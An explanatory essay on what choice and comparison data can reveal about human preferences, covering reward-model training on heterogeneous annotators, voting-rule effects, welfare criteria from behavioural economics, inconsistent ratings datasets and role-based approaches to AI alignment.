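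Letting people abstain identifies non-preference, because α is the share who abstain. It doesn't reveal persistent disagreement, so a population of undecided people still looks the same as one split into two firm camps. Repeated forced choices do reveal persistent disagreement, but they can't distinguish people who waver between two preferences from people who mostly have none. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the two kinds of data together identify all three quantities.

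The proof assumes that people without a preference are equally likely to pick either answer. If they all pick the answer at the top of the screen, a 70% share for that answer could come from a population in which 30% prefer the other answer and nobody prefers the top one. Forced choices would then get even the direction of the average preference wrong. The proof also assumes that repeated choices are independent. Someone who remembers an earlier random choice and repeats it will look like someone with a firm opinion. Even a firm opinion doesn't necessarily reflect a person's values. For example, two people may consistently disagree because they understood the instructions differently.

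Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on data simulated from their own model, which checks the mathematics but not these assumptions. They simulated noisy questions, divided questions and questions on which people often had no preference, all with the same forced-choice percentages. A program given only the forced choices could tell these apart little better than by guessing. It succeeded reliably only when it also had both repeats and abstentions, using 512 forced choices and up to 64 observations of each additional kind per question. Their general guarantee is far more conservative, requiring about 36,000 forced choices, 9,000 repeated pairs and 570 answers with the option to abstain to be 95% sure of classifying one such question correctly.

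### A mild majority and an intense minority

The average direction shows which answer people choose more often, but not which one is better for them on average. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. But low-income students depend on this information.

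In this example, suppose that 80% of students prefer a general answer by 1 point, and the other 20%, the low-income students, prefer an answer about grants by 10 points. The grant answer is better on average by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, 80% of choices go to the general answer. The choices would split the same way if the low-income students preferred the grant answer by only 1 point, but then the general answer would be better on average by 0.6 points.

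Noise in the choices does not solve the problem. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the general answer would get 58% of the choices, because the majority often choose against their mild preference and the minority almost never choose against their strong one. But it would get the same 58% if everyone preferred it by 0.34 points. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that if there are at least two types of people and two answers, the ranking by average reward cannot be learned from anonymous comparisons under any continuous model of noisy choice.

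### Pooled training as a vote

A reward model trained on everyone's comparisons still ranks the answers. If all pairs appear equally often, it ranks them by average win rate, or Borda count, because training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average win rate matches the observed one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this holds with any hidden context, their term for information that affects people's choices but that the reward model does not receive, such as the annotator's identity. If people choose without noise, the Borda count depends only on where each person ranks an answer, so a strong preference counts no more than a weak one. The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average reward if hidden context makes the value of every answer vary independently and in the same way. The example of the grant answer does not meet this condition, because its value varies far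 more between students than the value of the general answer does.

In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally common types of people compare summaries of different lengths. Pooled training favours a summary that nobody strongly likes.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
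| Average win rate | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The ranking also depends on which comparisons the data contain. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, half the people give answers A, B and C rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. B has the highest average reward, at 5, compared with 4.5 for A and 4 for C. Pooled training also ranks B first if C makes up 2% of the alternatives, but it ranks A first if C makes up 4%.

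To see how common this is, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and estimated how much groups with different political leanings valued each response. Changing how often each response appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top response for 136. The comparisons were simulated, and many responses describe a person's plans or opinions rather than something they would choose, so the figures are only a rough guide to chatbot data.

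Developers can also introduce hidden context. In one public dataset, some annotators judged which answer was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful, but the reward model isn't given the instruction that applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgements preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, but was useless at judging helpfulness. A model trained on both sets of judgements preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time.

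Their remedy is to learn a spread of values for each answer, although Fang and colleagues showed that comparisons alone do not fully identify it. Scoring each answer by a value near the bottom of its spread reduced the rate to 13.4% in the best version, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This caution is useful for harmful requests, but it could also penalise an answer that most people dislike slightly and a few people need.

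*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) points out that developers may adopt a voting rule in this way without intending to. The rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who wants an answer to win can help it by ranking its strongest rival below answers they like even less.

### Choosing from three answers

A developer may want to know which types of people exist, as well as how to combine their preferences. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, ask when anonymous choices reveal the types. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as accuracy and length, with weights that differ between people. They also assume an unlimited number of people, each making one choice.

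Choices between two answers are not enough to show what disagreement between people means. Suppose that short, medium and long answers differ only in length. Half the people give an answer β more points for each step up in length, and the other half give it β fewer. People then split evenly on every pair, whatever β is, so two strongly opposed groups look the same as a population that doesn't care about length.

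If people instead pick one of all three answers, the medium answer gets 33% of the choices when β is 0, 24% when it is 1 and 12% when it is 2. The size of the disagreement now affects the frequencies. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of choosing an answer that is better by a small amount x is

1/2 + x/4 − x³/48 + …,

with only odd powers of x. Averaging over people can reveal the average of x and of x³, but never the average of x², which measures how far tastes spread. The formula for three answers also includes even powers.

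Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 theorem by Jeremy Fox and co-authors showing that choices from three or more answers identify the whole distribution of weights. For the theorem to apply, the features must vary freely in a region around zero, people's tastes must be unrelated to the answers they see, and extreme weights must not be too common. Without an assumption about rewards like the one used here, even choices from every possible menu can leave the mix of orderings unknown, as in Fishburn's example.

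The same assumption lets two-way choices reveal the average reward, through the term x/4. In the grant example, suppose the second answer mentions grants only briefly, so that everyone's reward difference is a tenth as large. The majority then choose almost at random, while the minority still clearly favour the mention of grants, so the general answer's share falls from 58% to 47%. If everyone had originally preferred the general answer by 0.34 points, its share would have stayed just above 50%. This is consistent with the result from Shirali and colleagues, which allows rewards for the brief and the full answer to be unrelated. But the inference relies on the noise formula being exactly right, including for people who barely care which answer they get.

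Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on simulated people, each with one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each person chose once among three phrases. An algorithm alternated between estimating each person's type and training a language model for each type. The table shows how often the best model for each personality predicted that personality's preferences in new pairs.

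| Training | Personality 1 | Personality 2, its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| Types inferred from two-way choices | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| Types inferred from three-way choices | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Types known, with more data | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Three-way choices improved the results for the two opposed personalities, but they were still far below the results for known types. Identification guarantees success only with unlimited data, and one choice per person gives an algorithm little information.

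Two-way choices can also identify people's weights if each person makes enough of them. The log-odds of each choice give one equation, so a person has to make at least as many different comparisons as there are features, and many more if the choices are noisy. LLaMA 7B, a fairly small language model, has a representation of 4,096 numbers, according to Liu and colleagues' survey of training on human feedback. Few people will make thousands of comparisons, so developers of personalised models have to assume that people differ in a limited number of ways.

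### What annotator identities add

Even two choices per person can help if the developer knows that they came from the same person. If the two choices concern different questions, they show which opinions occur together. If they concern the same question, they show how much people's choice probabilities vary, as in Saravanan and colleagues' model. Shirali and colleagues use this variation to correct the training of a language model, so that the model moves closer to the average reward. Their correction is an approximation that works best when people differ only moderately, and for the students in the grant example it would predict that an impossible 116% of choices go to the general answer.

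Shirali and colleagues can learn the average reward exactly if representatives of every type label every pair. Their method keeps only the pairs on which all the representatives agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that everyone picks a, divided by the probability that everyone picks b, is the product of the individual odds of picking a over b. The logarithm of this product is the sum of everyone's reward differences, which gives the average.

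Discarding disagreements can waste nearly all the data. Suppose four of five representatives prefer the general answer by 1 point and the fifth prefers the grant answer by 10. All five agree in about one of every 190 comparisons, and then they almost always pick the grant answer, because four people with mild preferences are far more likely to all choose against them than one person with a strong preference is. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method of this kind that trains the language model directly, without a reward model, must discard the disagreements. In a test with simulated preferences about length, the method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%.

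Developers can instead use all the data by training a reward model for each type and averaging them. Some developers infer a separate reward function for each person. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) splits each person's comparisons into two parts. The developer infers the person's preferences from one part and uses them to score the answers in the other.

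Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study a model that adapts to a new person from examples of their choices, without further training. They prove that a simple version can remain wrong about some people even with unlimited examples. This version summarises a person's choices as an average, then multiplies the average by fixed numbers learned from other people. But the average does not grow in proportion to the strength of a preference. With one feature and a standard pair of answers, weights of 1, 2 and 4 give averages of 0.46, 0.76 and 0.96. A multiplier that is right for the weight of 1 gives estimates of 1.6 and 2.1 for the other two, instead of 2 and 4.

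Sun and colleagues conclude that two-way choices are insufficient and add response times, which improved predictions in their experiments. But the three averages in this example differ, so a model that could apply a curved function would recover all three weights. The failure comes from the simple model. Many varied choices by one person can still identify that person's weights if the noise formula is right.

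Knowing who gave each response also helps with interpreting ratings. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) uses the PRISM dataset, in which people rate chatbot answers from 0 to 100. It starts with a single reward model for everyone, then fits an offset and a slope for each of 1,394 people. The offset reflects how generous a person's ratings are overall, and the slope reflects how many rating points they give for each point of reward. To avoid relying too much on a few ratings, the method pulls each person's offset and slope towards the average.

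This reduced the typical error in predicting a person's ratings from 25.5 to 23.3 points (8.6%). Much of the gain came from the offsets and appeared even when Raj shuffled the rewards. Six characteristics, including age, education and politics, were poor substitutes for knowing who the person was. Only gender was clearly related to the fitted numbers, and it accounted for 1.8% of the variation in offsets.

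Adjusting the scores for each person with a positive slope and an offset left the accuracy on pairs of answers at 68.3%, because this cannot change which of two answers scores higher. The adjustment captures how people use a rating scale but gives everyone the same ranking of answers. A model that infers separate weights for each person can also capture differences in what they prefer.

### What stays incomparable between people

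If Anna rates two answers 50 and 90, and Ben rates them 60 and 70, Anna may care four times as much about the difference, or she may use more of the scale. Comparisons leave the same ambiguity. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that scores are comparable only between items that similar training comparisons connect. No comparison connects Anna's reward for an answer with Ben's, because each of them chooses by their own preferences. Their choices therefore don't give their reward functions a shared zero point, or a shared unit unless the observer knows how noisy each person's choices are.

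The zero point of each person's rewards does not matter if the developer ranks answers by average reward, because adding a constant to all of Anna's rewards raises every average equally. It matters if the developer wants to help whoever is worst off. Suppose Anna's rewards for two answers are 4 and 1, and Ben's are 2 and 3. The lowest reward is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second, so the first seems fairer. Adding 5 to both of Anna's rewards changes none of her choices, but the lowest rewards become 2 and 3, so the second answer now seems fairer. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, a rule that combines people's rewards separately for each answer can avoid this problem only if it uses a weighted average.

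Chidambaram and colleagues avoid the problem differently, by minimising the largest regret of any group. Regret is the difference between the best a group could have had and what it gets, so the zero point cancels out, but the unit still matters. Doubling all of Anna's rewards doubles her regret, just as it doubles her influence on an average.

The Bradley-Terry model sets the unit by assuming that everyone is equally noisy. In the grant example, this implies that low-income students have ten times as much at stake as the others, so the grant answer wins on average. Another observer could rescale the rewards so that every student has 1 point at stake, and say that the low-income students are more consistent because they choose more carefully. This explanation fits every student's choices just as well, but it makes the general answer win.

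## What can be concluded when several explanations fit equally well?

The two explanations of the students' choices lead to different recommendations, and an observer cannot tell which explanation is true by seeing more choices of the same kind. The observer does not always need to know, because some conclusions hold under both.

### Comparisons that survive inconsistent choices

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) sets out the welfare criterion that misranked the supermarket customer's products. It uses only choices and ranks option x above option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If they sometimes choose x over y and sometimes y over x, it leaves the two unranked. For people who satisfy the consistency condition, it gives the usual ordering. The table applies it to three people from earlier sections who violate that condition.

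| Person | Choices | Comparisons that survive | Left unranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuter | A over B, B over C, C over A, and A from all three | A above B, B above C | A and C |
| Diner | Chicken over steak, either over frog's legs, and steak from all three | Chicken and steak above frog's legs | Chicken and steak |
| Tea-party guest | Always the second-largest of slices 1, 2 and 3 | Slices 2 and 3 above slice 1 | Slices 2 and 3 |

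The commuter's ranking has a gap, since A is better than B and B is better than C but A and C are unranked, but it can't contain a cycle. If A were better than B, B better than C and C better than A, then whichever route the commuter took when all three were open, a better one would have been available. By definition, people never choose an option when a better one is available. This argument relies on the choice made when all three routes were open, and an observer who knew only the three pairwise choices would find a cycle and have no route to recommend.

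Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no criterion can rank more pairs than theirs without sometimes contradicting the person's choices. If another criterion ranks x above y and theirs does not, the person must have chosen y from some menu that contained x, so the other criterion implies that this choice was a mistake.

Choices may also change with the circumstances, such as the time of day or which option is the default. In that case x is better than y only if the person never chooses y over x. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a 1990 experiment in which students put a price on a coffee mug. The median price was $3.12 among students who chose between the mug and money, but $7.12 among those who already had the mug and could sell it. By this criterion, for someone whose prices matched these medians, the mug is better than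 any sum below $3.12, worse than any sum above $7.12, and unranked against sums in between.

An observer has to decide which features belong to an option and which to the circumstances. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if somebody else made the decision. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its colour belongs to the option.

For example, the tea-party guest never takes the largest slice, so the criterion ranks even the smallest slice above it. A host who followed the criterion would rather serve the guest the smallest slice than the largest. But the guest may only mind taking the largest slice, and be delighted to be served it. If the observer describes the options as "slices that the guest takes", the criterion no longer misleads the host, but it also doesn't help the host decide which slice to serve.

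### Consistent mistakes

A criterion that never contradicts people's choices also reproduces their mistakes. The employer who interviews candidates in alphabetical order always hires c over d, although she would give d a higher score, so the criterion ranks c above d. If someone always picks whatever makes them least happy, the criterion ranks all their options backwards.

Bernheim and Rangel reply that an observer may exclude choice situations where there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Suppose someone chooses x after hearing the options described, but y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read, the observer should rely on the choice of x. The evidence could also come from a brain scan, a test of what the person knew, or the person's own admission that they overlooked something. Excluding situations never removes a comparison between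 options, and it may add some.

Under this approach, a choice is a mistake if the person made it in a suspect situation and it conflicts with their choices in other situations. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. The visitors avoid cars they have noticed, and these other choices show that they don't want to be hit.

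The employer is a harder case. An observer could exclude her choices between c and d because she stops before interviewing d. But if she never compares the two, no remaining choice shows which is better for her. When nearly all of someone's choices are suspect, as may happen with dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest relying on the choices of similar people whose reasoning is unimpaired.

We can't settle which of people's choices to respect just by asking them. Suppose someone plans on Monday to skip dessert on Tuesday, but orders it when Tuesday comes. If we ask them on Monday which decision should count, dessert is still a day away, as it was when they made the plan. Bernheim and Rangel treat the answer as one more choice, which may conflict with the others.

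Excluding a choice because the person was inattentive requires a normative assumption, even when the inattention is well documented. In *Which choices merit deference*, Ferreira discusses another filter, which keeps only the choices people make after rational deliberation. Using it requires evidence about how each choice came about.

### Starting from a theory of mistakes

Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, assume that a person has one true preference ordering and that circumstances distort it. The observer starts with a theory that lists, for every possible true ordering, the orderings the person might display. An ordering could be the true one if its list includes every ordering the person has displayed. If no ordering meets this condition, the data refute the theory.

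In one of their examples, a person always sees options a, b and c in alphabetical order. Their choices follow the ordering c, a, b on Mondays and a, c, b on Fridays. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion leaves a and c unranked. But suppose the person takes the first option that is good enough, or the best one if none is, and has higher standards on some days than on others. On Mondays they pass over a and take c, so a is not good enough that day and c is better. They also choose a over b on Mondays, so b is not good enough either and a is better than b. The true ordering must therefore be c, a, b.

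This theory is testable. In one version, the person cannot go back to an earlier option and must settle for the last one if none is good enough. They would then choose b from {a, b} on Mondays, but they choose a, which refutes this version.

A theory can even reverse a comparison on which all the choices agree. In another example, a person ranks four options as (c, b, a, d) on one occasion and (d, b, a, c) on another. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks b above a because b is above a both times. Rubinstein and Salant instead suppose that anyone who reverses two options far apart in their true ordering also reverses everything in between. Since c and d swap ends, one of the two reports must contain such a large mistake. Only two true orderings fit both reports, (c, a, b, d) and (d, a, b, c), and both put a above b. If the first is true, the person swapped only a and b on the first occasion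 and reversed their whole ordering on the second.

More data affect the two approaches differently. Observing someone in new circumstances can only create conflicts between their choices, so Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks fewer pairs. In Rubinstein and Salant's approach, new observations eliminate candidate orderings, so the conclusions become more definite. But these conclusions depend on the theory. When several theories remain possible, Rubinstein and Salant keep every ordering that fits at least one of them. If two theories imply opposite rankings of a and b, the observer again can't say which is better.

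### Predictions that hold under every reward

An observer who cannot identify a person's reward function may still be able to predict how the person would respond to a new policy. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) studies when this is possible. A counterfactual is a prediction about behaviour under conditions that did not occur, and it is identified if every reward function that fits the data gives the same prediction.

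For example, the three reward functions that fit the behaviour of the employee who stays late differ only by potential shaping. A bonus for staying late does not change that difference, so they all predict the same response to the bonus. They also make the same predictions if one of several actions is forbidden or every reward is doubled. We can also identify how much the bonus benefits the employee, because shaping changes each state's value by the same amount whether or not there is a bonus.

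The candidate explanations give different predictions for policies that change the dynamics, such as letting her start late the next morning. Their predictions can also differ when a policy changes only part of the reward by an unknown amount, for example if free coffee halves the effect of being tired, whether she likes or dislikes being tired.

| Possible reward function | Stays late now | Stays late with free coffee |
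|---|---|---|
| Staying late earns 10, being tired costs 10 | 73% | 99.6% |
| Staying late earns 1, being tired costs nothing | 73% | 73% |
| Staying late earns nothing, being tired earns 1.11 | 73% | 62% |

Kalouptsidi and colleagues find both identified and unidentified counterfactuals in each of their applications, which concern firms entering and leaving a market and farmers deciding how to use their land.

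When the explanations give different predictions, an observer can report the range of those predictions. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues show in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals* that if the outcome of interest is a single number, its possible values form an interval, and explain how to compute the ends. Suppose an observer knows only that a tired day takes away between 0 and 2 points from the employee. Her behaviour then implies that staying late gives her between 1 and 2.8 points. If staying late no longer made her tired, she would do it between 73% and 94% of the time.

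These results are more useful to economists than to engineers. Rawat and Rust observe that economists mainly infer rewards to evaluate policies, while computer scientists mainly do so to train agents. An economist can check whether a particular prediction is identified, but an AI system that acts for someone over a long period will face many changes that nobody listed in advance.

### Acting on several possible rewards

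An AI system may have to act before anyone knows which reward function is true. Suppose an assistant considers three explanations of why the employee stays late. She may love her work, mildly like it, or want to go home but lose track of time. The table shows how valuable three actions would be to her under each explanation, compared with doing nothing, and the average if the explanations are equally likely.

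| Action | Loves her work | Mildly likes it | Wants to go home | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear her evening for work | 12 | 3 | −6 | 3 |
| Order a taxi and cancel her evening work | −9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Remind her of the time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Clearing her evening is best on average, but the reminder is the only action that helps her whichever explanation is true. Compared with clearing her evening, the reminder scores 11 points lower if she loves her work, 1 point lower if she mildly likes it, and 9 points higher if she wants to go home. On average, it scores 1 point lower.

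The average depends on how likely each explanation is, and her behaviour can't show this if all three explanations predict it equally well. If the first two are equally likely, clearing her evening is best on average when the probability that she wants to go home is below 40%, the reminder is best between 40% and 50%, and the taxi is best above 50%.

Averaging also requires all three reward functions to be in the same units. Multiplying the "wants to go home" column by 1.5 does not change what the assistant should do if that explanation is true, but it changes the averages to 2, 1.5 and 2.5, so the reminder is now best. The reminder is better than doing nothing under every explanation, whatever the units.

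A cautious system that acts only when an action is better than doing nothing under every candidate reward function can help only if some reward functions can be excluded. If the candidates include both a reward function and its negative, any action that is better than doing nothing under one is worse under the other, so the system would never act.

It may be better to ask her. If the assistant knew which explanation was true, it could gain 12, 3 or 9 points depending on the explanation, an average of 8. Acting on a reliable answer would therefore gain up to 5 points more than acting on the average.

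### Answers made up on the spot

The assistant should ask only if the employee has an answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of the ratings used to train language models do not reflect preferences people had before they saw the question.

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave essentially unrelated answers. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey greatly changes the distribution of answers. In experiments, people chose one gamble over another but put a higher value on the one they had rejected, or judged a treatment differently depending on whether they read that 90% of patients survive or that 10% die.

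Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes, where a person answers without having a preference, from constructed preferences, which people assemble from whatever considerations come to mind. A constructed preference still carries some information. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, developers can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. Non-attitudes and ratings from people who misread the task carry no information about values.

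To see how common such answers are, they looked for similar items that the same person had rated twice on a scale from 0 to 100. In PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings, 20% of 683 such pairs differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, 36% of 673 pairs did. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms participant gave the highest possible harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and the lowest to a reworded version.

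Among the PRISM pairs, 44 involved the same prompt, answer and language model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They selected these 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the 57% does not apply to ratings in general. They also made the classification themselves, partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about that kind of content. Some of the PluriHarms differences may be reasonable too. A reader could mistake one of the reactor prompts, about how to maximise power output, for an ordinary engineering question.

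The inconsistency can affect what a model learns. People who were more consistent than the median rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. Leaving out the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The stricter verdicts aren't necessarily more genuine, since someone who gives every prompt the highest rating is also perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent people would produce better reward models.

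They propose four tests of whether a rating reflects a real preference:

- People rate the same item again on another day.
- They rate items that mean the same thing but differ in wording.
- They compare the same two answers in both orders.
- They rate several items that involve the same value, to see whether their positions fit together.

These tests can't detect people who consistently answer a different question from the one intended. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may pass every test. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and statistical comparisons between groups to find such differences.

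### The inner rational agent

When people choose inconsistently, many economists try to work out what they would have chosen with full information, attention and self-control. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. They argue that it treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how this inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

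They test the idea with a thought experiment about a cafeteria. Joe chooses cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has the same tastes and feelings as Joe, but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all the available information. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine which is better overall. If they don't, he can take the more prominent one, as Joe does, without making an error in reasoning.

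If we insist that a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to settle on a ranking of cake and fruit, perhaps arbitrarily. Infante and colleagues reply that he would have made up this ranking, so it would not tell us what Joe really prefers.

They accept that some choices are mistakes. If two suppliers sell identical electricity, paying the higher price is an error, because the prices rank the offers regardless of what the customer thinks. But no such ranking shows whether $3.12 or $7.12 is the right price for a mug.

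The criticism applies to Rubinstein and Salant, who assume that a single true ordering exists. It has less force against Bernheim and Rangel's basic criterion, which leaves cake and fruit unranked, although Infante and colleagues find that criterion rather unhelpful. In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) questions Infante and colleagues' objections, including the claim that purified preferences have no basis in psychology. But according to them, Hausman himself denies that sound reasoning always produces a complete ranking.

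### Aligning AI with roles instead of preferences

If people's preferences are partly formed on the spot, they may be a poor target for AI systems. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct preferences from more basic reasons and values, which they cannot always weigh on a single scale. A reward function leaves out these reasons. Preferences also change over time and between contexts, so it is unclear what it would mean for an assistant to match them when someone uses it for years and for many purposes.

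Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead follow standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. The people affected by the system would negotiate and agree on these standards, which could differ between systems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still see a use for learned rewards in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values against one another.

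This would reduce how much developers need to infer from behaviour. A standard might require assistants to ask before rearranging someone's evening. The employee's assistant could follow it without knowing whether she loves her work. But to help her, a good assistant still has to find out what she wants, which brings back part of the original problem. People's judgements about the standards could also depend on wording, although people can at least debate and revise standards openly.

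### Stable values and poor measurements

A person's values may be more stable than their answers to a questionnaire, so inconsistent answers do not prove that the person has no underlying values. Infante and colleagues describe how Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker defend this view. Their example is a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to earlier hypothetical questions. Bleichrodt and his co-authors attribute the inconsistencies to "deficiencies in our measurement instruments". They recommend asking people to reconsider conflicting answers where possible, and otherwise estimating how strongly the person distorts probabilities and overweights losses, then removing both effects.

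A simplified version of this method gives a definite price for the mug. Suppose someone's selling price is higher only because they give extra weight to losing what they already have. The weight is then 7.12/3.12, or about 2.3, and setting it to 1 gives a price of $3.12 in both situations. But this assumes the extra weight is an error. If losing a mug really is worse for this person than never having had it, the correction removes something they care about.

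The ratings data give this defence some support. Most of the similar pairs in PRISM differed by less than 15 points, and in PluriHarms, 71% of ratings of equivalent prompts differed by no more than 15. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another. They also expect a genuine preference to predict what people choose and to fit their related attitudes. If people do have stable values, better questions should make their answers more consistent, and those answers should predict choices that the questions did not cover.

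But careful questioning may also create the consistency that researchers find. Infante and colleagues recount how the statistician Leonard Savage broke a rule of his own theory when he first considered a version of the Allais paradox. In one choice, he preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the other, he preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000.

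Savage then pictured the prizes as depending on a ticket numbered from 1 to 100. In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 paid the same whichever option he picked, and tickets 1 to 11 offered the same alternatives in both choices. He concluded that tickets 12 to 100 were irrelevant, so he should answer both questions the same way, though he admitted he still felt drawn to his original answers. He would give the same answers whether picturing the tickets had helped him discover what he had preferred all along or had led him to form a new preference.
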